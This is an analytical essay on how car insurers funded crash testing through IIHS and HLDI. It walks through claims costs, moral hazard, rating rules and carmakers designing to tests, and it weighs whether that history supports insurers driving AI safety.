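# Insurer-funded crash testing as a precedent for insurers driving AI safety

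## What car insurers pay for, what they fund, and the argument from precedent

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is an American research nonprofit that crash-tests new cars and publishes ratings of how well they protect people. Car insurers fund it and its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which gathers insurers' claims records and publishes losses by make and model. According to IIHS, carmakers redesigned their vehicles to do better in its tests. Several writers on AI policy now cite that history as a reason to expect that insurers could make AI safer too. Whether the comparison holds depends a good deal on who buys car insurance, whose losses it covers, and who ultimately pays.

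### One crash, from impact to payment

An insurer agrees to pay for certain losses in return for a regular payment, called the premium. A car policy combines several types of coverage, and a single crash can lead to claims under most of them.

Suppose Ana, driving in Ohio, glances at her phone and runs into the back of Ben's car, which has stopped at a light. Both cars need repairs, Ana has hurt her wrist, and Ben has hurt his neck. The crash is Ana's fault, so her insurer pays nearly everything, under four parts of her policy. The amounts below are averages that HLDI published in December 2025 for cars from model years 2022 to 2024.

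Ana's collision cover pays for damage to her own car. It is first-party cover, which means it pays for the policyholder's own loss. HLDI's *Collision coverage* (2025) gives an average payment of $10,267. Collision cover usually carries a deductible, the first part of each loss, which the policyholder pays. A second HLDI fact sheet with the same title puts the typical deductible between $251 and $500. If Ana's deductible is $500 and the garage charges $10,767, she pays $500 and the insurer pays the average $10,267.

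Ana's insurer pays for the damage to Ben's car under property damage liability. Liability cover pays for harm to others for which the policyholder is legally responsible. The average payment for damaged property is $6,015, according to HLDI's *Property damage liability coverage* (2025). Ben's neck injury costs more, and Ana's insurer pays for it under bodily injury liability, where the average claim is $24,281, according to HLDI's *Bodily injury liability coverage* (2025). Ana's own wrist injury comes under medical payments, another first-party cover, where the average claim is $4,674, according to HLDI's *Medical payment coverage* (2025).

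That comes to $45,237, much more than an ordinary crash costs. Many crashes injure nobody, and about half of all collision claims in 2024 came to less than $5,000. The 5% of collision claims that reached $25,000 or more accounted for nearly a quarter of the claim dollars HLDI counted.

State law decides some of this. Ohio is one of 33 states where the at-fault driver's insurer pays for the other side's injuries. In the 17 states with no-fault insurance, Ben would claim for his neck injury on his own policy whoever had caused the crash, as Huang explains in *Auto insurance*, a guide from HLDI. Most states require liability cover. No state requires collision cover, though a lender may, according to *Auto Insurance*, a guide from NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators.

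Once Ana has reported the crash, she has little more to do. Her insurer decides whether and when to settle, and hires the lawyer if Ben sues. If Ben would rather not wait, he can claim for his car on his own collision cover, and his insurer can then seek the money from Ana's side. This is a recovery action, or subrogation, in which an insurer that has paid a loss claims against the party responsible for it. If Ana's brakes had failed because of a manufacturing defect, that claim could have been against the carmaker.

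Ana's premium has to cover her share of all such crashes. HLDI calculates the yearly cost of each type of cover by multiplying how often owners claim by the average payment per claim. For collision, 5.9 claims per 100 insured vehicle years at $10,267 each comes to about $604 per car per year. Bodily injury liability adds $193, property damage liability $118 and medical payments $48. For a car with all four covers in a state like Ohio, the total is roughly $960 a year before the insurer's running costs. About two thirds of that pays for first-party losses, and the rest goes to people like Ben, who did not choose Ana's insurer.

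The design of both cars affected these bills. A stiffer or softer front end would have changed the repair cost, and a better head restraint might have prevented Ben's neck injury. Engineers use the term "crashworthiness" for how well a vehicle protects its occupants in a crash. Crash avoidance is separate; automatic braking in Ana's car, for example, might have prevented the crash. Ana's insurer pays for Ben's neck injury, so it has a financial interest in the seat of a car it does not insure.

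### Moral hazard

Ana also has less reason to worry about a crash once an insurer has promised to pay for it. Economists call this moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) defines it as the reduced incentive to take care when risk passes to an insurer. The potential problem grows with the amount the insurer promises to pay.

Insurers can counter this in several ways. The deductible makes Ana bear part of any loss herself. A premium that depends on her accident record gives her a reason to avoid accidents. Insurers can also rule out the worst cases with an exclusion, a clause that removes a kind of loss from cover. Car policies, for instance, exclude harm that the driver causes on purpose.

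In car liability insurance, the problem is probably modest to begin with. Baker and Swedloff argue in *Regulation by Liability Insurance* (2013) that a serious crash is nearly as dangerous to the driver who causes it as to anybody else, so the fear of a lawsuit adds little to the fear of injury. They also note that the liability part of a car policy has no deductible, perhaps because insurers want to hear about accidents promptly.

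Insurance encourages carelessness, a problem known as moral hazard, but an insurer that works hard enough to prevent losses might more than offset it. Trout calls this a net regulatory effect, meaning that insurers reduce harm overall compared with a situation where people have no insurance and only liability, the market and self-interest restrain them. Scholars agree that insurers sometimes achieve this but disagree about how often. Supporters cite insurers who fund safety research or enforce safety codes. Doubters cite insurers who underpriced risk to win customers, and others who encouraged policyholders to hide information that might expose them to lawsuits.

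### IIHS and HLDI

Three insurance associations founded IIHS in 1959. Together they represented more than 500 car insurers and about 80% of the American market, according to IIHS's *Who we are*. At first, IIHS passed insurers' money to universities and other organisations that worked on highway safety, and did no research of its own.

In 1968 the IIHS board of governors voted to turn the institute into a scientific research organisation, and in 1969 William Haddon Jr., a physician who had been the first federal highway safety chief, became its president. Under Haddon, its work expanded from preventing crashes, mainly by focusing on drivers, to every means of reducing the losses from them, including vehicle design. In 1972 IIHS set up HLDI to collect the data insurers wanted on crashes and repair costs. IIHS opened its own test centre, the Vehicle Research Center in rural Virginia, in 1992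 and issued its first crash-test ratings in 1995.

For its fiftieth anniversary in 2009, IIHS drove a 1959 Chevrolet Bel Air and a 2009 Chevrolet Malibu into each other at 40 miles per hour. The Malibu's passenger compartment stayed intact, while the Bel Air's collapsed around the dummy in the driver's seat. The crash clearly illustrates crashworthiness, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement over those fifty years came from insurers rather than from regulators, courts and the carmakers' own engineers.

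The two institutes collect different kinds of evidence. IIHS crashes cars in a laboratory, tests features such as headlights and automatic brakes, and studies drivers and roads. HLDI uses loss data, which records how often insurers pay claims on a given product and how much they pay. The data comes from companies with over 85% of the US private car insurance market and spans six types of coverage: the four in Ana's crash, the personal injury protection used in no-fault states, and comprehensive coverage for theft, hail and similar losses. HLDI publishes comparisons by make and model, but only the insurers that fund it get the fuller reports behind them.

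Those insurers now number more than 100 and write 94% of private car liability premiums in the United States, according to IIHS's *Membership*. Each pays a share of the joint budget in proportion to its liability premiums, so every new member lowers the bill for the rest. An insurer that collects a tenth of the members' combined premiums pays a tenth of the budget, which would be about $3.4 million based on IIHS's 2024 income of about $34 million. New members start at 20% of their full share and reach 100% in the fifth year, subject to a minimum. In return, members get industry-wide loss data, software that identifies a vehicle's exact model and features from its serial number, and recall notices, which some members use to find someone to recover a fire claim from.

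IIHS's *Member groups* describes the institutes as "wholly supported" by the insurers and two insurance trade associations it lists. The insurers range from Allstate and State Farm to small farm-bureau mutuals, and no carmaker is among the funders.

### The carmakers were not the policyholders

The insurers' customers were drivers, but it was carmakers that changed their designs. The company that made Ana's car did not buy her policy and had no part in settling her crash. It would not have paid a higher premium if its cars had been twice as dangerous.

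People who describe insurers as private regulators usually mean the power an insurer has over its own policyholders. An insurer can raise Ana's premium, set her deductible or decline to renew her policy. It can't do any of this to the company that designed her car, because it has no contract with that company. Most of the tools in Trout's list, such as deductibles, monitoring and conditions of cover, require an insurance contract with the party the insurer wants to influence. Safety research and lobbying don't, and they make up most of the history of IIHS.

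Baker and Swedloff's 2013 survey of car insurance likewise found no insurer that gave drivers individually tailored safety advice. Insurers only urged drivers in general to wear seat belts and supervise teenagers. Their most significant efforts went into research, public education and pressure for regulation. Some insurers have since begun monitoring individual customers more closely with devices that record how they drive, but these devices still affect only driver behavior.

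Crash testing gave carmakers information. According to IIHS, car buyers consult its published ratings, and manufacturers who want those buyers design with the tests in mind. Any moral hazard therefore arose among drivers, who held the insurance, while any gain from better design came from carmakers, who changed the product.

### The argument in six premises

The law professor Gabriel Weil (2026) argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that IIHS is a better model for the most advanced AI than auditors whom developers choose and pay, because insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk. Trout (2026) makes a similar argument in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, citing the insurers' crashworthiness ratings. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that sells AI insurance, and its founder likewise told Fortune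 (2025) that "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing".

Neither Weil nor Trout sets the argument out step by step. Put in order, it needs six premises:

1. Insurers bear losses that the design of a product affects. Ana's insurer paid for an injury that a different seat might have prevented.
2. Insurers can tell safer products from worse ones, whether by testing them, by comparing claims, or both.
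3. Rival insurers will share the cost of finding out, even though each would benefit if the others paid.
4. The findings change what makers build. Insurers cannot order a redesign, so somebody else has to act on the findings: buyers, regulators, courts or the makers themselves.
5. Harm falls as a result. It must fall further than it would have done without the insurers, and by more than any carelessness that insurance itself encourages.
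6. AI resembles cars in these respects.

If all six premises are true, there is good reason to expect insurers to drive AI safety as they drove car safety. The first five are about cars and can be checked against decades of crash tests, claims records and court cases. They are also fairly independent. Carmakers could redesign their cars to score well in a test (premise 4) without making them much safer on the road (premise 5). An insurer could have excellent data on which products are dangerous (premise 2) and still prefer that a competitor pay for the research (premise 3).

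Premise 6 contains five claims, because the resemblance has to hold separately for each of the other premises. It also requires deciding who corresponds to whom. The developer, the company that builds an AI model, seems to correspond to the carmaker, and the deployer, a business that uses the model, corresponds to Ana. On that reading, the equivalent of car insurance is cover that deployers buy, which affects developers indirectly. Weil instead proposes legally requiring developers themselves to carry liability insurance. The equivalent for cars would have been for Toyota's own liability insurer to test Toyota's cars and base Toyota's premium on the results.

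## Why competing insurers paid for shared research

In 1959, car insurers were already paying claims for injuries caused by poor car design, such as chests crushed by steering columns, but the industry spent most of its safety money on improving drivers. Insurers began spending it on vehicle research about a decade later, after people outside the industry persuaded them to.

### From better drivers to better cars

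Carmakers fought early safety standards by arguing that drivers caused crashes and should prevent them. Insurers at first joined them in promoting driver education and traffic laws over standards for vehicle design, according to *Access to Health Care as an Incentive for Healthy Behavior* (Wiley, 2014). The carmakers' motive is obvious, since driver education didn't require them to redesign their cars. The insurers' position also seemed reasonable, because preventing drivers' mistakes should reduce claims.

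Injury epidemiologists, who study injuries across a population much as others study disease, convinced insurers that better vehicle design promised larger gains in safety and larger savings. Wiley writes that this "drove a wedge between insurers and manufacturers". The most important of these epidemiologists was William Haddon, who later became president of IIHS.

Haddon (republished 2021) set out his case in *The Pre-Crash, Crash, and Post-Crash Parts of the Highway Safety Problem* around the end of 1967, while he was still federal highway safety chief. He traced it to a pilot named De Haven, who had survived a serious crash in the First World War and wondered why others had died in much milder ones. In 1942 De Haven published a study of people who had survived falls of up to 150 feet. Researchers at an air force base and two universities later confirmed his main conclusion, that the human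 body can survive very large impacts if it is properly packaged.

Haddon divided the problem into what happens before, during and after a crash. Suppose a drunk driver leaves the road at night and hits a bridge pillar. Before the crash, the drinking matters, and poor road signs or worn brakes might too. During the crash, the driver's injuries depend on the seat belt, the door latches, the steering column and whether the pillar has a guard rail. Afterwards, survival may depend on a fuel tank that doesn't leak and an ambulance crew that knows first aid, which many American towns did not require at the time. Driver education can help only before the crash, and only with the driver's behavior.

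The steering column was Haddon's best example. He wrote that for seventy years designers had made steering shafts like a spear aimed at the driver's chest. In the autumn of 1966, three of the four major American carmakers introduced columns that absorb energy as the driver hits them. Haddon cited preliminary research suggesting that these reduced deaths and injuries among drivers by 70 to 80%. That was probably too optimistic, but his argument doesn't depend on the exact number. With the new column, the driver in the example would be just as drunk and hit the same pillar, but would be more likely to live.

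Haddon estimated that at least one car in five would at some time be in a crash where someone was injured by hitting the interior, and that one in thirty would injure or kill a pedestrian. These estimates countered some people's objection that crashes were too rare to be worth designing for. Insurers needed little convincing because they were paying the claims.

Safer car design had another advantage for anyone trying to reduce claims, because it also protects people who ignore advice. Noked (2010), in *Providing a Corrective Subsidy to Insurers for Success in Reducing Traffic Accidents*, cites studies in which most drivers rated themselves as better than average. People who think this way can assume a lesson on dangerous driving is about somebody else, but a better steering column still protects them in a crash.

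Insurers came to crash safety research fairly late. Congress had passed two highway safety acts in 1966, and federal rules required energy-absorbing steering columns and shoulder belts in new cars from the start of 1968. IIHS's board voted to make it a research organisation that same year. The basic science came from the military and universities, and insurers added steady money and a permanent organisation for the work. IIHS recalled at its fiftieth anniversary that when insurers appointed Haddon, Thomas Morrill of State Farm praised the ability to "bring unbiased scientific data to the table".

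### Splitting the bill

An insurer can believe all of this and still prefer that its competitors pay for the research. In an illustrative case, a research programme costs $23 million each year and reduces the combined claims of all car insurers by $100 million. An insurer with a tenth of the market saves $10 million. If it paid for the whole programme, it would lose $13 million a year, while its rivals would save $90 million without contributing. Only a company with more than 23% of the market would save more than it spent by paying alone.

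If every insurer instead pays in proportion to its size, the same company contributes $2.3 million, saves $10 million and is $7.7 million better off. It therefore has good reason to accept a deal in which it pays a tenth of the cost, even though it won't pay all of it.

The deal is still fragile. If the company stops paying and the programme shrinks by a tenth, the industry's savings fall by $10 million. The company bears only $1 million of that loss and saves $2.3 million in dues, so it gains $1.3 million by leaving. Every insurer of the same size or smaller has the same incentive to leave, but if they all do, the programme ends and they all lose. Economists call this a collective-action problem.

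Benefits reserved for members, such as HLDI's fuller loss reports, are one way to hold such a group together. In the example, self-interest alone would justify staying only if those benefits were worth at least a little over $1.3 million a year to the company. Working through trade associations probably helped too, because IIHS's founders could approach hundreds of insurers that were already dues-paying members.

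The $23 million is close to the actual annual average. Insurers contributed $600 million to IIHS and HLDI between 1999 and 2024, according to *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program* (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026). That total is not adjusted for inflation, and it funded the institutes' work on drivers and roads as well as crash tests. The $100 million in savings is invented. Schumacher and colleagues estimate how many lives the crash tests saved and what society would pay to save them, which is different from the money insurers saved.

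The research did not have to achieve much to pay for itself, though. Noked puts the crash costs that American insurers cover at roughly $100 billion a year, so $23 million of shared research would have recovered its cost if it reduced insured losses by even 0.025%. Insurers could therefore think Haddon's approach worth trying without being very sure he was right.

### Why insurers and not somebody else

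Drivers would also have gained from the research, and carmakers might have too. Trout gives three reasons why insurers paid for it instead. There were far fewer insurers to organise than drivers, who numbered in the hundreds of millions. Insurers could capture savings that a carmaker could not. And buyers had more reason to believe an insurer's verdict on a car than the verdict of a company trying to sell it.

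Insurers as a group save money from safety features that mainly protect people other than the car's buyer. Trout's example is a headlight that doesn't blind oncoming drivers. A carmaker can't charge much for it because the buyer gets little benefit. But insurers also cover the oncoming drivers, so together they gain whichever car has the headlight.

The three associations that founded IIHS represented more than 500 insurers. Trout writes that three major auto insurers with 80% of the market had to coordinate, but these were the associations, not individual companies. Five hundred competitors are much harder to organise than three, so the case depends more on the associations than Trout's version suggests. An industry without established trade bodies might have found it much harder to coordinate, even with the same potential savings.

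Trout also concedes that such cooperation among insurers is "the exception, not the rule". This deserves some weight because it weakens the case for AI insurance, which his employer sells. He states that his employer did not fund the article. The history of IIHS shows that rival insurers can share the cost of safety research, but it is poor evidence that they usually will.

### Who keeps the savings

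The arithmetic so far assumes that insurers keep the money when claims fall. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, writing for the Cato Institute, give two reasons to think that insurers benefit. Once a customer has paid the premium, the insurer keeps whatever it saves by preventing a loss. And an insurer that finds a cheap way to reduce risk can lower its prices and take customers from its rivals.

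IIHS research doesn't help one insurer take customers from another, as a private discovery could, because a safer car reduces the claims of every insurer that covers it. Insurers do save money on policies they have already sold, but not for long, because competition pushes premiums down when customers renew. Drivers then receive most of the benefit. In the illustrative example, the programme loses insurers money if they keep less than $23 million of the $100 million.

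This objection is weaker than it looks, because if competition passes the savings on to customers, it should also pass on the cost of the research. Members pay in proportion to their premiums, so none has to raise its prices more than the others. Some of the largest members, including State Farm, are also mutuals, which are owned by their policyholders, so any savings they pass on to customers go to their owners.

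A more troubling possibility is that insurers do better when there is more risk. If insurers earn a profit of 5% on premiums, and premiums fall by $100 million along with claims, the industry's profit falls by $5 million. Avraham and Porat (2023) argue in *The Dark Side of Insurance* that insurers as a group therefore have a long-term interest in keeping risk somewhat above the level that would be best for society. Each company wants fewer claims this year, but the industry needs people to keep fearing accidents. Noked also doubts that fewer crashes mean higher profits in the long run.

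Avraham and Porat make an exception for extreme correlated losses, which strike many policyholders at once from a single cause. They think insurers do work to prevent these losses, because they could bankrupt the insurer. Ordinary car crashes instead produce a steady stream of mostly small, unrelated claims. On this theory, car insurers should have been among the last to pay for prevention, but they have paid for it since 1959.

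Avraham and Porat offer a partial answer. They argue that insurers campaigned hard for airbags but gave seat belts only lukewarm support because insurers tended to write off a car once its airbags had deployed, and preferred that predictable loss to unpredictable injury claims. A simpler explanation is that airbags protect people who don't buckle up. The same reasoning led Haddon to shift his focus from drivers to vehicles. The long-term incentive Avraham and Porat describe may well exist, but a fall in profits spread over decades and shared with every competitor seems to have mattered less than immediate claims.

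### Repair bills and the early bumper tests

Insurers also don't cover the full cost of crashes. Noked cites federal estimates that American crashes cost $231 billion in 2000, including medical care, lost work, property damage and traffic delays. Adding pain, suffering and loss of life raises the total to $433 billion. Insurers cover roughly $100 billion, which is 43% of the lower total and 23% of the higher one. No car insurer pays for the time other drivers lose in traffic behind a crash, which came to $26 billion.

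Insurers may do too little to prevent harm because they pay for only part of it. Suppose a measure costs $30 and prevents $100 of harm, of which insurers would have paid $23. Even if all insurers shared the cost, they would lose $7 as a group on a measure that saves society $70 overall.

Because of this gap, a car insurer that looked only at its own bills could also focus too much on property damage and too little on injuries and deaths. In HLDI's figures for recent cars, damage to vehicles and other property makes up about three quarters of the yearly cost of the four types of cover in Ana's crash. In the federal estimate that includes pain and loss of life, property damage is about a seventh of the total. The comparison is rough, because the figures are more than twenty years apart and other insurers, such as health insurers, pay for some injuries, but the difference is large enough to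 matter.

According to The News Wheel's *Insurance Institute for Highway Safety*, IIHS started with bumper tests in 1969, around the time insurers told it to collect data on the cost of repairing cars after crashes. IIHS credits the tests with leading to the first federal bumper standard, which makes them one of the earliest cases in which insurer-funded research changed what carmakers had to build. But they are an awkward example for anyone who cites IIHS as a safety precedent, because stronger bumpers saved on repairs after minor car park collisions that were unlikely to hurt anyone.

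Such a bumper may not even save drivers money. Suppose a sturdier bumper adds $150 to the price of a car and prevents $100 of repairs over the car's life. Insurers' claims fall by $100, and insurers don't pay the $150. If competition makes them pass on the whole saving, the driver pays $100 less in premiums but is still $50 worse off. With the numbers reversed, the driver would be $50 better off. Claims records alone can't show whether the bumper saves drivers money, because they don't include what the car buyer paid. The bumper that is cheapest to repair is also not necessarily the one that does least harm to a pedestrian. In 1967 Haddon had complained about front ends with sharp ridges that designers had never thought of as hitting people.

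But insurers did not limit IIHS to research on repair costs. Within a few years it was crashing cars from behind to show that their fuel tanks could rupture and burn. Much later it tested the guards that stop a car from sliding under the back of a lorry. Such crashes can be horrific, but they can't account for much of what an ordinary insurer spends on repairs. Haddon and his successors evidently had some freedom to focus on preventing injuries, even though their funders' largest bills were for vehicle damage.

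## How a crash test becomes a rating and changes a design

IIHS began rating new cars in 1995 with the moderate overlap front test. Federal testers were already running cars squarely into a barrier, which mainly tests the seat belts and airbags. IIHS chose an off-centre crash because it is harder on the car's structure (IIHS, 2025). It now runs a tougher version of that test and publishes the scoring rules in enough detail to follow a car from impact to rating.

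### The moderate overlap test, step by step

The car hits a barrier at just under 40 miles per hour, and only the 40% of its width on the driver's side makes contact. According to IIHS (2026), this represents a crash between two identical cars heading toward each other at that speed, slightly offset. A dummy the size of an average man sits in the driver's seat. Since 2022, a dummy the size of a small woman has sat behind it.

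Sensors in the driver dummy take 32 measurements, from the acceleration of the head to the force along each shin. IIHS sorts these into four body regions and rates each region good, acceptable, marginal or poor. The table gives some of the limits in IIHS's *Moderate Overlap Crashworthiness Evaluation 2.0 Rating Guidelines* (2024). Any measurement above the limit in the last column is poor.

| Driver reading | Good up to | Acceptable up to | Marginal up to |
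|---|---|---|---|
| Head injury criterion, a score based on head acceleration over 15 milliseconds | 560 | 700 | 840 |
| Chest compression | 50 mm | 60 mm | 75 mm |
| Estimated risk of a knee, thigh or hip injury | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| Foot acceleration, in multiples of gravity | 150 | 200 | 260 |

For most readings, the line between acceptable and marginal is a published reference value for significant injury. For the head, that line is a score of 700, which is also the most that the federal airbag rule allows. A car at the federal limit would therefore earn only an acceptable head rating, and would need a score 20% lower to earn a good one. The limit for a good foot rating comes from tests with volunteers and dummies, and corresponds to jumping from about the height at which people start to fear injury.

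The worst reading in each body region sets the rating for that region, so a carmaker can't make up for one bad reading with several very good ones. If the head reading is excellent but the neck reading is marginal, the car gets a marginal rating for head and neck.

Engineers also measure intrusion, which is how far the crash pushed the car's structure into the cabin. They compare the positions of seven points, including the lower dashboard, the footwell and the brake pedal, before and after the crash, and check how much the door opening has shrunk. The structure rating usually follows the majority of these measurements, but it is rarely more than one level better than the worst one. IIHS rates structure separately because a dummy has only one size and one seating position. A footwell that collapses just short of the dummy's shins could still break a taller driver's legs.

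High-speed video shows whether the belts and airbags controlled the dummy's movement. Every car starts this part with a good rating and gets demerits for specific failures. It gets three if most of the driver dummy's head passes through the plane of the side window, and ten, which is enough for a poor rating, if a door opens.

IIHS then converts all these ratings into points and adds them up. A total of 0 to 5 is good, 6 to 10 acceptable, 11 to 24 marginal, and anything higher is poor. Suppose a car has an acceptable rating for structure, which adds 4 points, and an acceptable rating for the driver's legs and feet, which adds 1. If everything else is good, the car totals 5 points and just earns a good rating overall. A marginal rating for the rear passenger's chest would add 10 more points and drop the car two levels to marginal.

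The weights reflect which injuries are most dangerous. A poor rating for the driver's head or chest costs 20 points, while a poor rating for the legs and feet costs 6. A single poor rating for a body region or the structure can't make the car's overall rating poor, but a serious fuel leak or an overheating battery can. These figures come from the May 2024 guidelines. Some may have changed, since IIHS's *Test protocols and technical information* lists a third version issued in February 2026.

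The procedure clearly separates cars that protect a dummy from cars that don't, at least in this one crash. That supports the second premise of the argument from precedent, that insurers can tell safer products from less safe ones. The procedure also involves a fair amount of judgement, because people chose the limits and weights and review the video.

### Why IIHS added more tests

Few cars did well when IIHS introduced its tests. In 1995, about half the vehicles it rated were marginal or poor in the moderate overlap test. Since the 2013 model year, nearly all have been rated good in the original version of that test. Once every car gets the top rating, the test no longer helps buyers choose between cars or gives carmakers a reason to improve. IIHS has responded by making tests harder, retiring them, or looking for types of crash that cars still handle badly.

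IIHS turned to side crashes in 2003. These caused about a quarter of deaths among people in passenger vehicles, and SUVs were becoming a larger share of traffic. The government's side test hit the car with a barrier shaped like another car. IIHS built one shaped like the front of a midsize SUV or large pickup, which strikes higher up. It weighed 1,500 kilograms and hit the car at 50 kilometres per hour, according to IIHS engineer Mueller. Carmakers responded with stronger pillars between the doors and made side-curtain airbags standard. In 2021 IIHS introduced a version of the test with a heavier, faster barrier and 82% more crash energy.

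In 2009, IIHS added a roof test for rollover crashes. The government already rated how likely a vehicle was to roll over, so IIHS measured how well the roof would hold up if it did. A machine pressed an angled metal plate down on the roof and recorded how much force the roof could withstand. IIHS stopped the test in 2022, after federal rules began requiring roughly the roof strength it had required for a good rating.

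IIHS rated head restraints from 1995 to 2022 because neck sprains and strains are the injuries people report most often in car insurance claims. Ben suffered this kind of injury when Ana drove into the back of his car. In December 2025, IIHS published a protocol for a new whiplash test.

IIHS introduced the small overlap test in 2012 after trying to find out why people were still dying in frontal crashes in cars with good frontal ratings. One of its studies found that 20 to 25% of the serious injuries and deaths in frontal crashes of newer vehicles happened when only the outer edge of the front was hit, according to The New York Times' *Risks Higher for Front-Seat Passengers in Some S.U.V. Crashes, Tests Show* (2016). This can happen when a car clips a tree or a utility pole.

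In the new test, a car going 40 miles per hour hits a rigid barrier with 25% of its width. The barrier misses most of the structure that carmakers design to crumple and absorb energy. The force goes into the front wheel, the suspension and the wall behind the engine, and can push the wheel back into the driver's footwell, according to Claims Journal (2012). The dummy moves sideways as well as forward, so its head can slide off the front airbag. IIHS's *Small Overlap Frontal Crashworthiness Evaluation Rating Protocol* (2024) gives a car one demerit if the driver's head partly slides off the airbag and two if the airbag hardly restrains the head.

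Most models were rated marginal or poor at first. Work Truck quoted Adrian Lund, then the president of IIHS, explaining why: "Most automakers design their vehicles to ace our moderate overlap frontal test" and the federal one. Volvo, an exception, had already been running similar small overlap tests, and its S60 had the strongest structure in the first group that IIHS tested. Volvo's work shows that a carmaker could find and fix the problem without insurers, but most of its competitors had not done so before IIHS began publishing ratings.

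### From a rating to a redesign

IIHS's influence depends on how much carmakers care about its ratings. Car-review websites such as Edmunds and Consumer Reports display the ratings prominently. Since 2005, IIHS has also given Top Safety Pick and Top Safety Pick+ awards to vehicles that do well across its tests, and it credits the awards with speeding up improvements.

A rating gives a carmaker a reason to spend money on safety if it changes what people buy. Liu, Ranjan and Shiller (2020) point out in *Are Coarse Ratings Fine?* that this incentive comes from buyers who are nearly undecided between one company's car and another's. Loyal customers may care a great deal about safety, but if they would buy the same car anyway, a better rating earns the company nothing extra from them. A carmaker could therefore invest too little in safety even if every buyer were perfectly informed.

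The Nissan Kicks is a recent example of a design change that followed a rating. The small SUV, which Nissan redesigned for the 2025 model year, earned a poor rating in the moderate overlap test, which now emphasises the back seat. Nissan changed the rear seat belts in June 2026, and vehicles built after that earn a good rating and a Top Safety Pick award, which IIHS (2026) announced in October. Hyundai made a similar fix in November 2025, when it changed the rear seat belt buckles in its Palisade. Only Palisades built after that change qualify for Top Safety Pick+.

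Belts and buckles are fairly easy to change in the middle of a model's life. Structural changes are harder, but 13 manufacturers made them to 97 vehicles in the four years after the small overlap test began. Nearly three quarters of these vehicles then earned a good rating.

This is strong evidence that carmakers respond to IIHS ratings, but the evidence on why they respond is weaker. WardsAuto (2026) reports that dealer surveys have suggested that good safety ratings help sell certain models, which fits the idea that carmakers want to please buyers. Hyundai also promoted its good small overlap results when competitors did badly. But carmakers may have other motives, such as avoiding lawsuits or bad publicity, and a quick redesign doesn't show which motive was behind it.

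IIHS makes it easy for engineers to design with its tests in mind. It publishes its test procedures, drawings of its barriers, and calculators that convert test results into ratings. A carmaker can build the barrier, crash its own prototypes, and find out roughly how a car will score before it goes on sale.

IIHS sometimes bases a rating on a crash test run by the carmaker. When it launched a passenger-side version of the small overlap test in 2017, it didn't have time to test every car that might qualify for an award, so it let carmakers submit video and data from their own tests if the model already had a good driver-side rating. IIHS staff assigned the rating and ran occasional audit tests, according to IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings in new passenger-side* (2017). The AI insurer who told Fortune that Toyota doesn't do the crash testing was therefore only partly right,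 because Toyota may run some of the tests, though IIHS still writes the rules and decides the rating.

### The back seat

By 2022, the original moderate overlap test could no longer distinguish between new cars, but it had measured only protection for the driver. IIHS added a second dummy in the back seat to encourage similar progress in protecting rear passengers. In the first round, 2 of 15 small SUVs were rated good, 1 acceptable, 3 marginal and 9 poor, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers*. The Honda CR-V and the Hyundai Tucson were among those rated poor.

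The chest rating shows how such a rule can change a design. IIHS rates a car no better than marginal for the chest if the tension in the rear shoulder belt exceeds 5.9 kilonewtons. In most vehicles, a belt restraining a dummy of this size will exceed that limit unless it has a device that tightens it early in the crash or one that limits its force. IIHS doesn't require either device, but most carmakers need at least one to get a good rating.

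The dummy's chest sensor created another problem. It records less compression when the belt lies higher on the chest, so a carmaker could have improved its score just by moving the belt up, whether or not this protected anyone. IIHS corrects for this with a figure called the Chest Index, which is

measured compression ÷ (1 − 0.005 × (belt height − 17)).

IIHS adjusts the compression reading only when the belt is more than 17 millimetres above the sensor. Suppose the sensor records 30 millimetres of compression with the belt 57 millimetres above it. The belt is 40 millimetres above the standard 17-millimetre position, so IIHS divides 30 by 0.8 and gets 37.5, which it rounds down to 37. A good rating requires 35 or less, so this car is only acceptable, although the raw reading would have been good.

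The correction makes comparisons between cars fairer, but IIHS notes in its guidelines that the Chest Index doesn't fit the curves researchers have developed to relate chest compression in this dummy to a person's risk of injury. The index can therefore show that one belt system is better than another, but not how likely a passenger is to be hurt.

IIHS also changed its scoring after it had begun publishing results. In February 2024 it applied a new method to nearly 90 vehicles it had already rated, and the overall rating changed for 13 of them (IIHS, 2024). The cars themselves had not changed, so a buyer comparing an acceptable car with a marginal one was relying partly on scoring choices that IIHS was still making.

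The awards then gave carmakers a stronger reason to improve the back seat. For 2025, a vehicle needed at least an acceptable rating in the updated test to win Top Safety Pick, and a good rating to win Top Safety Pick+. The number of winners at the first announcement fell from 71 in 2024 to 48 in 2025, according to Autobody News' *Tougher IIHS Criteria Slash 2025 Safety Award Winners*. For 2026, IIHS required a good rating for either award. Even so, 63 vehicles had qualified by March, 15 more than a year earlier.

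### Designing to the test

A car that does well in a test may do much worse in a slightly different crash. IIHS had an unusually clear way to check this, because it could run the small overlap test on the side of the car it didn't rate.

IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports the results of crashing seven small SUVs at the same speed on the passenger's side. All seven had good driver-side ratings, but only the Hyundai Tucson performed well enough for a good rating on the passenger's side. The Buick Encore, Honda CR-V and Mazda CX-5 would have been rated acceptable, the Nissan Rogue and Subaru Forester marginal, and the Toyota RAV4 poor.

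The RAV4 shows how the gap arose. After it earned a poor driver-side rating in 2013, Toyota strengthened that side, and the 2015 model earned a good rating. When IIHS tested the 2015 model's passenger side, the structure pushed 13 inches further into the cabin than it had on the driver's side, and the passenger door opened. In the Rogue, the difference was 10 inches, and the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off.

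Toyota told The New York Times that it had taken "immediate steps" for the driver instead of waiting until it could re-engineer both sides. This defence has merit, because every car has a driver and many have no front passenger. Suppose there is a front passenger on a quarter of trips, and a carmaker can afford either to strengthen the driver's side of two equally popular models or to strengthen both sides of one. If each model makes 100 trips, the first option protects 200 drivers, and the second protects 100 drivers and 25 passengers. IIHS had encouraged carmakers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more vehicles quickly. But by 2016 the test was four years old, and Becky Mueller, who led the study, told the newspaper that "the short term doesn't last forever".

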